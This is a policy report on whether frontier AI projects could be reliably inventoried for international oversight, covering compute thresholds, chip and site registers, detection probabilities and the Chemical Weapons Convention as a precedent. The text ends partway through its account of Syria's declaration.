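# Can frontier AI projects be reliably inventoried for international oversight?

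## What an inventory of frontier AI projects would be

An inventory of frontier AI projects would be a list of the organised efforts to build the most capable AI systems, kept by an international body for oversight. It would include each project's developers, models, chips and sites. Frontier AI here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, roughly the definition in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists who advise the United Nations. A body that wants to cap training, require tests or license developers has to know who its rules would apply to. This report examines how complete its list could be.

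That question became practical on 21 September 2026, when leaders of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission issued a joint statement, which appears in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to consider founding an international body that could set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. The leaders did not mention a list of projects, but such a body could not call governments together over a threshold without knowing about the project that crossed it.

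By the next day, 21 countries had signed. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not. The absence of the United States and China matters most because their companies lead the field. An inventory without those two would mainly cover countries with little to declare.

No international inventory of frontier AI projects exists today. The September signatories asked states only to explore an institution that might one day need one, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an international system for reporting large training runs as an idea under discussion. The closest planned record is a public repository of evaluation findings. On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed the Prime Minister of Canada's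 *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), agreeing to set up the repository and publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. It would show how certain models performed in tests, but not which other models are in training.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have been holding separate talks with each other. An AI dialogue was one of the main results of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, although at first only China announced it as a formal outcome. In the one earlier attempt, officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the talks did not continue after the administration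 changed in Washington.

China and the US opened their new dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that, during Xi's state visit later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

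Little has happened since. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the line or what would count as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).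 The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November session on AI, so it is unclear whether one took place.

None of these accounts mentions an exchange of lists. An alert line does not need one, because each government can report its own accidents without knowing about the other's projects. For an inventory, someone in each government would have to compile the national list and vouch for it, and it is not currently obvious who that would be. According to the Asia Society analysis, the people in both countries who know how to evaluate frontier models mostly lack authority, and the officials with authority mostly lack the technical knowledge.

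### Developers, models, chips and sites

An entry in the inventory could stand for any of four things, and the choice largely settles what the inventory leaves out.

The shortest inventory would list only developers. According to the Asia Society, the US government's testing centre for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary arrangements with five of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI). These five already make up a fair part of the American frontier. But a list of developers would not show how many projects each one runs or how large they are. It would also omit a new company, or a laboratory inside a ministry, until somebody noticed it.

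Listing models gets closer to what worries governments, since the dangerous capabilities, if there are any, are in the model. But a model is finished only when training ends, so unless developers report their plans, the list will include only models they have already trained. An American executive order of June 2026, for example, encourages developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release, when most of the training is normally complete. American agencies are to use a classified benchmark to decide which models the order covers, so an international body could not simply adopt the same criterion. Because models are software, one entry may also correspond to copies in many places.

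Much of the writing on verification starts with chips because they are physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives several reasons: frontier training requires large amounts of computing, the equipment is bulky enough to detect, its capacity is measurable, and a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But a count of chips doesn't show what they are used for, since the same hardware can train a frontier model or answer customers' questions about a phone bill. It also may not show who uses them, because many developers rent computing power. In November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, as AsiaOne reported. A register of chip owners would not identify those customers.

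Inspectors can visit sites, but there are many of them, and most have nothing to do with frontier AI. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* reports that Australia hosts 160 data centres, with 90 more in development, but has no frontier models of its own. Whoever compiles the inventory would have to separate the sites that train large models from the rest. The same article points to early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help with this. Even the remaining sites would not match projects one to one, because a building may serve several developers, and a developer may train a single model across several buildings (distributed training).

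To be useful for oversight, an inventory would therefore have to link all four, recording which developer is training which model, on how many chips and at which sites. Linking them is laborious, but it is also the step most likely to reveal an omission. If a manufacturer's records show 60,000 chips going to a company that has declared sites for only 40,000, for example, there is reason to ask where the other 20,000 are.

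### Correctness and completeness

Most of the entries would come from declarations, the formal reports that a state or developer makes about its own activities. An overseer can ask whether a declaration is correct, meaning that what it states is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it includes everything the party should have declared. Completeness became a prominent concern through nuclear inspection, where inspectors learned to treat it as a separate task.

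Suppose a developer declares one training site with 50,000 chips. To test whether the declaration is correct, inspectors go there and count the chips. If they find 70,000, it was false. The count may be tedious and the developer may object to the visit, but the inspectors know where to go. To test whether the declaration is complete, they have to find out whether there is a second site. No document gives the address of an undeclared site, and visiting the first may offer no clue, since the declaration of that site can be accurate however many others exist.

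The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Under the scheme it describes, developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that supply the computing would check that the notification exists before granting access to large amounts of computing. The Board judges this technically feasible but does not assess whether it is politically feasible. The scheme would help make an inventory complete for projects that rent computing, since suppliers would turn down a developer that had notified nobody. It would help less where a developer owns its data centres, because the supplier and the developer are then the same company, and less still in a country that has not joined.

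### From training compute to a number of chips

An overseer needs a unit to say how large a missing project is, and two are in common use. The first is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The second is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. A chip twice as fast counts as two. This unit is convenient for adding up different chips, but it is a little crude. For example, Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent by arithmetic speed, even though it has considerably more memory, which helps with large models.

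FLOP describe the job and H100-equivalents describe the equipment. The conversion between them is:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × time)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^27 FLOP lasting 740 days would need about 20,000 H100s. An H100 has a top speed of 1.979×10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation it delivers about 7.9×10^14 FLOP per second. Over 740 days, or about 6.4×10^7 seconds, each chip contributes roughly 5.06×10^22 FLOP. Dividing 10^27 by that gives about 19,760 chips.

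The number of chips depends heavily on the assumptions. This example uses the H100's top speed for 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers the chip is half as fast, so at the same utilisation the run needs nearly 40,000 chips. Time matters even more. Training the same model in 90 days at the 8-bit speed takes about 162,000 chips. "A project of 10^27 FLOP" can therefore mean a fairly modest site or an enormous one, and anyone who looks for projects by looking for equipment has to specify which.

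The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months over the past decade. At that pace, the largest training runs grow about sixteenfold in 740 days, and a slow project ends up well behind them. It may still exceed a fixed compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a rule applies, so it could belong on the inventory even though it is no longer near the frontier.

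### What "reliable" means

An inventory of frontier AI projects can be very good at catching one kind of project and nearly useless for another, so a yes or no can't describe its reliability. A better measure is the detection probability, which is the chance that the overseer's checks find an undeclared project of a given size within a given time. A claim of reliability has to state the probability, the time and the size, as in "a 90% chance of finding, within a year, any undeclared project that uses 20,000 H100-equivalents or more." The claim is easier to meet if the minimum size is 200,000 and may be hopeless if it is 500.

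The time limit is easy to overlook. Imagine that the checks have a 10% chance each month of finding a particular project, and that each month is independent of the last. After a year the chance of having found it is 72%, and after 740 days it is 92%, which sounds respectable. After three months it is 27%. If training takes three months, the overseer will probably learn of the model when it is finished. (A project that fast would need far more chips, so its monthly chance of discovery ought to be higher than 10%. How much higher is an empirical matter.)

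The detection probability also determines how reassuring it is when a search finds nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a rival has an undeclared project of the relevant size, and checks turn up nothing. If the checks had a 90% chance of finding such a project, the government should now put the chance that one exists at about 2%. If they had only a 50% chance, it should put it at about 11%. A state deciding whether to hold back its own developers might accept a 2% risk but not an 11% risk. Treating every large data centre as suspect would raise the detection probability, but each false alarm would use up an inspection and some goodwill.

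Writers on verification disagree about how high these probabilities could go, although most have considered compliance with an agreement rather than an inventory itself. The Lowy Institute article calls verification the major obstacle to an agreement on slowing frontier AI and argues that states can build the tools for it, as they did for nuclear arms control. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks that verifying a comprehensive ban is technically almost impossible. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he cites the secrecy of advanced work, the great number of users and the speed with which the technology spreads. The number of users and the speed of spread are strong objections to listing every capable AI system, but much weaker ones to listing projects that each need tens of thousands of chips,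 for which secrecy remains the main objection.

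## Deciding what counts as a project

Judging whether an inventory is complete requires first deciding what belongs on it. There are roughly four ways to decide: by what a project's leaders say they want to build, how much computing the project uses for training, what its models can do, or who runs it. The resulting lists differ considerably. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, gets from zero to two entries, depending on the method.

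### By aim, compute, capability or developer

An inventory could select projects by their stated aims, since an overseer would want to know about attempts to build superhuman AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, took roughly this approach in its surveys of projects working towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks). This method would include a three-person company that promises such a system on its website but miss a large company that trains a far stronger model and calls it an office assistant. Developers can also easily change how they describe their projects.

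*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, proposes a treaty that would forbid anyone to seek superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because proving that a developer intended to build it would be very hard, any unauthorised training above the treaty's compute limits would be presumed to be an attempt to do so.

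Applying a compute threshold doesn't require judging anyone's motives, but a threshold alone would include projects that few people worry about. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the examples of a weather model, a chess program and a speech transcriber, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, and exclude all three because they can do only a narrow range of tasks. California and New York likewise limit their laws to models built for general use. A more serious problem is that a compute threshold would miss very capable models trained with little compute.

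Most people would choose capability as the criterion if they could measure it in time. Under the EU's AI Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission expects that level to rise, so a model that qualifies one year may fall short the next, even though it is just as useful to a criminal as before. Timing is the bigger problem. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training. A list based on capability would therefore consist mostly of finished models.

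The remaining option is to go by the developer's size, for example by its spending or revenue. New York's legislature originally wanted to cover companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the legislature chose spending because most AI developers did not yet have much revenue. The final law uses revenue instead. A revenue threshold can miss a company that trains a frontier model on investors' money before selling anything, or a government laboratory, which may never have revenue.

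### Thresholds in law

The EU AI Act's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers allocate computing well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can, on its own initiative, designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

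Under a separate rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

California set its compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. *California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA, a collection of AI legislation, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have some duties, but the heavier ones apply only to large developers. An earlier version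 of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee.

New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has the same two tests. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law also covered models derived from a frontier model by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) until it was amended. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "person" as an individual, company or other nongovernmental body, so the law would not cover a government's own project. It also would not cover academic research at New York's accredited universities.

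### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Most treaty drafts also start from compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Later drafts give specific compute figures, but these differ widely.

Scher and colleagues propose the strictest rules. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. Models that already exist when the treaty begins could receive up to 10^23 FLOP of further training. Each country would also have to register every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location and its chips' types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000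 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many.

The registration limit on clusters supports the limit on training, because a developer that stayed below it could break the training limit only very slowly. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times larger, so the same cluster would need about two years, even with the chips running at close to top speed.

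*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them, and finds that four specify thresholds. These four are by Scher and colleagues, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues (*A Narrow Path*), and Anthony Aguirre (*Keep the Future Human*). *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a license for training from 10^25 FLOP. They would also limit processing speed, measured in FLOP per second. The rough chip numbers in the table are based on the speed of an H100, which is about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision.

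| Law or proposal | Reporting, licence or monitoring | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | none |
| California and New York | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) |
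| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) |

The lowest and highest thresholds for a ban differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose a low threshold because they think one that is too high would do much more damage than one that is too low.

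### How many models cross each line

Scher and colleagues put the number of models above 10^24 FLOP at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months.

The figures for 10^26 are less reliable. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, but also says that no existing model meets the threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs. These claims are hard to reconcile, because the law covers a company only if it has trained such a model or begun to. The second claim also looks wrong for today's industry, since 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation would complete a run of 10^26 in about a month. The estimate of five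 to eight companies is more believable, but it counts developers, each of which may have several models above the threshold.

### Why a fixed line ages

Developers keep improving their training methods and data, so they need less computing to get the same performance. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes C FLOP to train today will take C ÷ r^t in t years. Suppose r is 3. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7×10^24, in three years. The compute needed for an equally capable model will fall below the American threshold almost at once and below the European one after a little over two years.

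The number of chips needed falls in proportion. At the 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation, training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 16,000 H100s. Three years later it would take about 600, and a site that small is much harder to find.

The result depends heavily on the assumed factor of three. If requirements halve each year, the same model still takes 1.25×10^25 FLOP after three years and stays above the EU's threshold. If they fall fivefold each year, it takes 8×10^23 FLOP and is below even the threshold for the ban that Scher and colleagues propose. Scher and colleagues describe the improvement as rapid. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to force thresholds down over time but do not give a yearly figure. An overseer would have to keep measuring the rate and might reasonably plan for a faster one than it expects.

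Meanwhile, the leading developers' training runs are getting bigger. If the largest runs keep doubling in size every six months, the rate given by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, they will be 64 times bigger in three years, and more and more models will exceed any fixed threshold.

So people can agree that a threshold is out of date and still disagree about which way to move it. It should rise if the overseer wants to follow only the few leading projects, but fall if the overseer wants to know about every project able to build a model as dangerous as today's best. On the assumptions above, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 1,700 after three years. A falling threshold seems right for an inventory meant to support limits on dangerous AI, but it adds the most entries and becomes harder to enforce each year.

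In practice, governments have been slow to change their thresholds and definitions. The AI Act allows the Commission to amend the threshold as technology improves. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that reviewing the threshold was among the year's priorities. Two months later, according to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. California's legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the text in AGORA, the state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year from January 2027, which the legislature can accept or reject.

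### Cases that blur the edge

**Post-training and reinforcement learning.** After the main training run, developers usually train a model further. Much of this post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Suppose a company uses 8×10^25 FLOP in the main run and adds 3×10^25 of reinforcement learning over the following months. The total is 1.1×10^26, so the model crosses California's threshold well after the main run has ended. California's law counts this later training, and the European Commission expects developers to keep counting for as long as they develop the model.

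An inventory also needs a rule for when an improved model becomes a new one. The Commission considers everything a developer builds from the same main training run to be one model, however many versions the developer releases. This keeps the list short, but a single entry may cover years of work and large changes in capability.

Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can give it much of the stronger model's skill for a fraction of the compute. The Commission requires a developer to count the compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, including data it later discards, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. A company could therefore use 5×10^24 FLOP to distil a model that took 10^26, and stay below the European and American thresholds. New York's original law would have covered this case if the distillation cost more than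 $5 million in computing. Removing that clause made the law simpler to apply, but eliminated the only one of these legal tests that deals with distillation directly.

**Unreleased models.** A developer may keep its strongest model for its own use. The American tests apply from the start of training, so whether a developer is covered doesn't depend on release. The European rules apply to models on the EU market. The Commission counts an internally used model as on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. However, the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model that a company uses only to speed up its own AI research could plausibly stay off the EU's list as long as the company doesn't sell it, even though it may be one of the most important models for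 an overseer to know about.

**Open-weight models.** Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model or train it further. If every modified copy counted as a project, the inventory would be useless. The EU's one-third rule avoids this, and the Commission says that few modifications currently reach the threshold. The rule works less well when several companies modify a model in turn. If four companies each add 30% to the training compute of the model they received, the last version has nearly three times the original compute, but none of the companies reaches the threshold if each one's share is measured against the version it started from. In the United States, the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a company making small changes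 to someone else's large model is not covered. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only host, license or build applications on others' models also fall outside New York's law.

xAI became part of SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company, in February 2026. A merger like this can change the developer's entry in an inventory even though the chips and models stay the same. To decide whether a developer is large, California and New York add up the revenue of all companies under common control, so a laboratory with few sales counts as large once a high-revenue company owns it. The inventory's keepers would have to decide whether to list the laboratory or the whole group, and record the change so that the project does not appear twice or disappear. New York's law partly addresses this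 by requiring large developers to file a statement of who owns them and renew it every two years or whenever a frontier model changes owner.

In California and New York, the frontier developer is whoever trains the model or initiates the training, and a company that only rents out the computing is not covered. When one company builds a model for another, the Commission similarly treats the one that puts it on the market under its own name as responsible. For a consortium, that is usually the coordinator. The register that Scher and colleagues propose would instead list computing clusters, regardless of who rents them. An inventory that links developers to sites needs both a record of developers and a record of clusters.

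### Counting DeepSeek

DeepSeek's position in August 2025 is a convenient test because Scher and colleagues estimate the compute used to train two of its models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, which the company made by training V3's base model further, took about 4×10^24 FLOP in total.

If projects are defined by stated aim, DeepSeek has one, since it has said publicly that it is pursuing artificial general intelligence. If they are defined by compute, the count depends on the threshold and on what counts as a model. At a threshold of 10^24 operations, both models qualify as separate entries, but the Commission's reading would treat them as a single model because they share a main training run. Neither model reaches 10^25 or 10^26.

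Counting by capability gives the least certain answer, which could be zero, one or two. Scher and colleagues describe V3 as near the state of the art at the time, but whether "near" is enough would depend on the benchmarks and on who judged.

These two models did not bring DeepSeek under the American laws, because neither reached 10^26 FLOP and the revenue test never applied. A spending test would probably have left it out as well. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, 3×10^24 FLOP takes about 2.1 million H100-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost a little over $4 million, compared with the $100 million threshold in the first version of New York's law. This covers only the final run, and a developer spends much more on experiments. If the rule were to list any developer with a model above 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek would be one entry.

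| Test | Entries for DeepSeek, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Stated aim | 1 |
| Compute above 10^24 FLOP | 2, or 1 if R1 counts as a version of V3 |
| Compute above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | 0 |
| Capability at the frontier | 0 to 2, depending on the judge |
| Developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | 0 |
| Developer with any model above 10^24 FLOP | 1 |

An inventory based on American law would have omitted one of the best-known AI developers in China and still been complete by its own standard.

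### Thresholds or a list of developers

The strongest argument for compute thresholds is that developers can tell before training starts whether they will cross one. This isn't possible with thresholds based on capability or revenue. The California legislature evidently values this, since its yearly review must consider whether developers can know in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it.

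Compute is also fairly hard to dispute. The European Commission accepts estimates based on the chips used and how long they ran. For many language models, it also accepts the formula 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in training. By this formula, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5×10^22 FLOP. An inspector with records of both the chips and the data could check one estimate against the other. Some room for dispute remains because the Commission tolerates an error of 30%, so a developer that reports 8×10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used just over 10^25.

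Scher and colleagues cite a precedent from arms control, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Such a limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it means the parties don't have to agree on what makes a test dangerous each time one takes place.

Listing developers has different advantages. There are few of them, and they change more slowly than their models. A company that trained a frontier model last year is probably training another one now, so its entry stays useful even if the overseer has not heard about the new run. Asking the company about all its work would also reveal models that fall between the thresholds, such as distilled or purely internal ones. The overseer would not have to decide whether R1 is a new model or a version of V3. New York will soon have a modest list of developers, because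 the office that administers its law must publish the names of the large developers that file statements.

Such a list still misses newcomers, which a compute threshold would help to catch. It would be sensible to combine the two by listing any organisation that has trained, or intends to train, a general-purpose model above a fairly low threshold, and then asking it to declare all its projects, including those below the threshold. California's definition of a frontier developer already has this form, but its threshold is high. An international threshold would need to be closer to 10^24 or 10^25 operations, and to fall as training methods improve. The revenue test would have to be dropped. New York's restriction to nongovernmental bodies would also have to be dropped, because a ministry's secret laboratory is the project other governments would most want listed.

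## The record of chemical weapons declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a precedent for governments agreeing to list their own secret projects. It bans chemical weapons and requires its 193 member states to report any they have, along with the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate in The Hague, collects and checks these declarations. The list has known gaps because Egypt, Israel and North Korea are not members. Omissions by members are more instructive. After the governments of Syria and Libya fell, their successors revealed weapons that the old declarations had left out.

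### How the convention builds its list

A new member has 30 days to submit an initial declaration. It must give the location, type and quantity of all its chemical weapons, and list every facility that has produced them since 1 January 1946. It must also list laboratories and test sites built mainly to develop them. Going back to 1946 helps inspectors check the declaration, because the amount produced should equal what the state has now plus what it used, destroyed or gave away. Inspectors can ask about any shortfall.

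Inspectors then go to the declared sites, count the weapons, seal the stores and watch the state destroy the contents. This tests whether the declaration is correct. It can also turn up hints that the declaration left something out, but only at sites the state declared.

The convention also covers the ordinary chemical industry, because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. It counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or manufacturing, and holds an amount that fits that use. Because a plant manager would struggle to apply this definition, the convention's rules for industry rely on three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and on yearly quantities. A fourth group covers most other organic chemicals, since a state could convert some of the plants that make them.

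| Group | Examples | Declaration threshold per year | Inspection threshold per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few peaceful uses | sarin, sulfur mustard | 100 grams for research and medical laboratories | every declared facility |
| Schedule 2: some peaceful uses | thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
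| Schedule 3: large commercial uses | phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The declaration thresholds run from 100 grams to 200 tonnes, a factor of two million. This range lets the rules be strict for the most dangerous chemicals without burdening every small factory. The AI laws now in force, by contrast, mostly set a single compute threshold for all general-purpose models. Chemical thresholds are easier to keep current than compute thresholds, which start to become outdated as soon as they are set. Sarin is as toxic as it was in 1997, and members left the schedules unchanged until 2019, when they agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents.

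Companies report to an office in their own government, which sends the OPCW a national declaration within 90 days of the end of each year. For chemicals on the schedules, governments also declare their plants' planned activities for the coming year. This is similar to requiring notice of a training run before it starts, except that a chemical plant's output usually changes little from year to year.

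Routine industry inspections are based on the declarations. Schedule 2 plants get 48 hours' notice and Schedule 3 plants get 120. In a normal year the OPCW carries out about 240 of these inspections, covering about 5% of roughly 5,000 sites. Coverage is thinner in countries with large industries because the convention limits how many Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants can be inspected per country each year. The limit is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites of these types, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive up to eight inspections a year, while one with 1,000 can receive up to 20, which covers 2% of its sites.

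### How well states declare their industry

The United States submitted its initial industry declaration in 2000, about three years after the May 1997 deadline, though it was not suspected of hiding plants. It had joined the treaty before its government had the legal power to make companies report the required information. That power came only after Congress passed a law in 1998 and the Commerce Department issued rules at the end of 1999. A state that joined an AI inventory before passing a domestic reporting law would be in the same position.

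Some states still send their yearly declarations late, and some send none. A missing declaration is hard to interpret, because a small country may have no plants above the thresholds, or its government may never have checked. The OPCW can write to the government and offer training for its officials, but it cannot search a country's factories to see which ones should have reported.

Trade provides a partial check. When a company ships a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical abroad, the exporting and importing states should both include it in their national totals, so a mismatch might reveal an unreported user. But the totals often disagree for innocent reasons. Customs codes cover several chemicals at once, countries treat mixtures differently, and a cargo may leave in December and arrive in January, so the two states count it in different years. The OPCW asks the two states to resolve each discrepancy,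 but discrepancies raise little suspicion because they nearly always have an innocent explanation. Comparisons of chip manufacturers' sales with developers' declarations are likely to be similarly noisy.

There seems to be no good estimate of how many declarable plants are undeclared. The OPCW could inspect randomly selected plants to estimate how many declarations contain errors, but this would miss plants that were never declared. Industry declarations are probably fairly complete in countries with working regulators, since most companies gain nothing by hiding a paint or pesticide plant. That is a reason for some optimism about commercial AI developers, for whom declaring would mostly mean extra paperwork, but not about states that want to keep their projects secret.

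### Clarification and challenge inspections

The convention gives members two ways to act on suspicion. One is to ask another state for clarification, either directly or through the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. That state then has ten days to answer. In October 2021, 45 states used this procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent. Russia replied within days, but largely with questions of its own.

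The second way is a challenge inspection, which was supposed to solve the problem of undeclared sites. Any member can request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other state has no right to refuse.

1. The requesting state names the site and gives its reasons.
2. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes.
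3. The inspected state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country.
4. The two sides negotiate over the boundary of the site, while inspectors monitor vehicles that leave it.
5. The state must give access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. It may cover equipment or restrict some rooms to protect unrelated secrets, a practice known as managed access.
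6. The team has up to 84 hours inside.

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect, although the OPCW practises them regularly.

Several things discourage states from requesting a challenge inspection. The requesting state has to explain its suspicion, which may expose an informer or reveal what its satellites can detect. The accused state may have up to five days' warning before inspectors enter the site. If they find nothing, it will say the inspection cleared it, even if the weapons were somewhere else. It could also request an inspection in return. Reluctance then builds on itself, because the longer the procedure goes unused, the more hostile the first request would look.

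States have therefore preferred quieter methods. In 2019 the United States said that Myanmar had failed to declare a chemical weapons programme from the 1980s, and sought to settle the matter through talks with its government. The threat of a challenge inspection evidently did not stop Syria from violating the convention. It may still deter other states, but this is difficult to test because nobody can count violations that never happened.

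### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention on 14 September 2013, a few weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area outside Damascus. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern politics, reports that Syria disclosed 41 facilities at 23 sites, based on OPCW documents. The counts may differ because Syria later amended its declaration.

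The results on correctness were very good. Syria gave up all its declared chemicals, ships took them out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. The OPCW also confirmed that Syria had destroyed all 27 of its declared production facilities. Anyone who looked only at these figures would have concluded that the programme was over.

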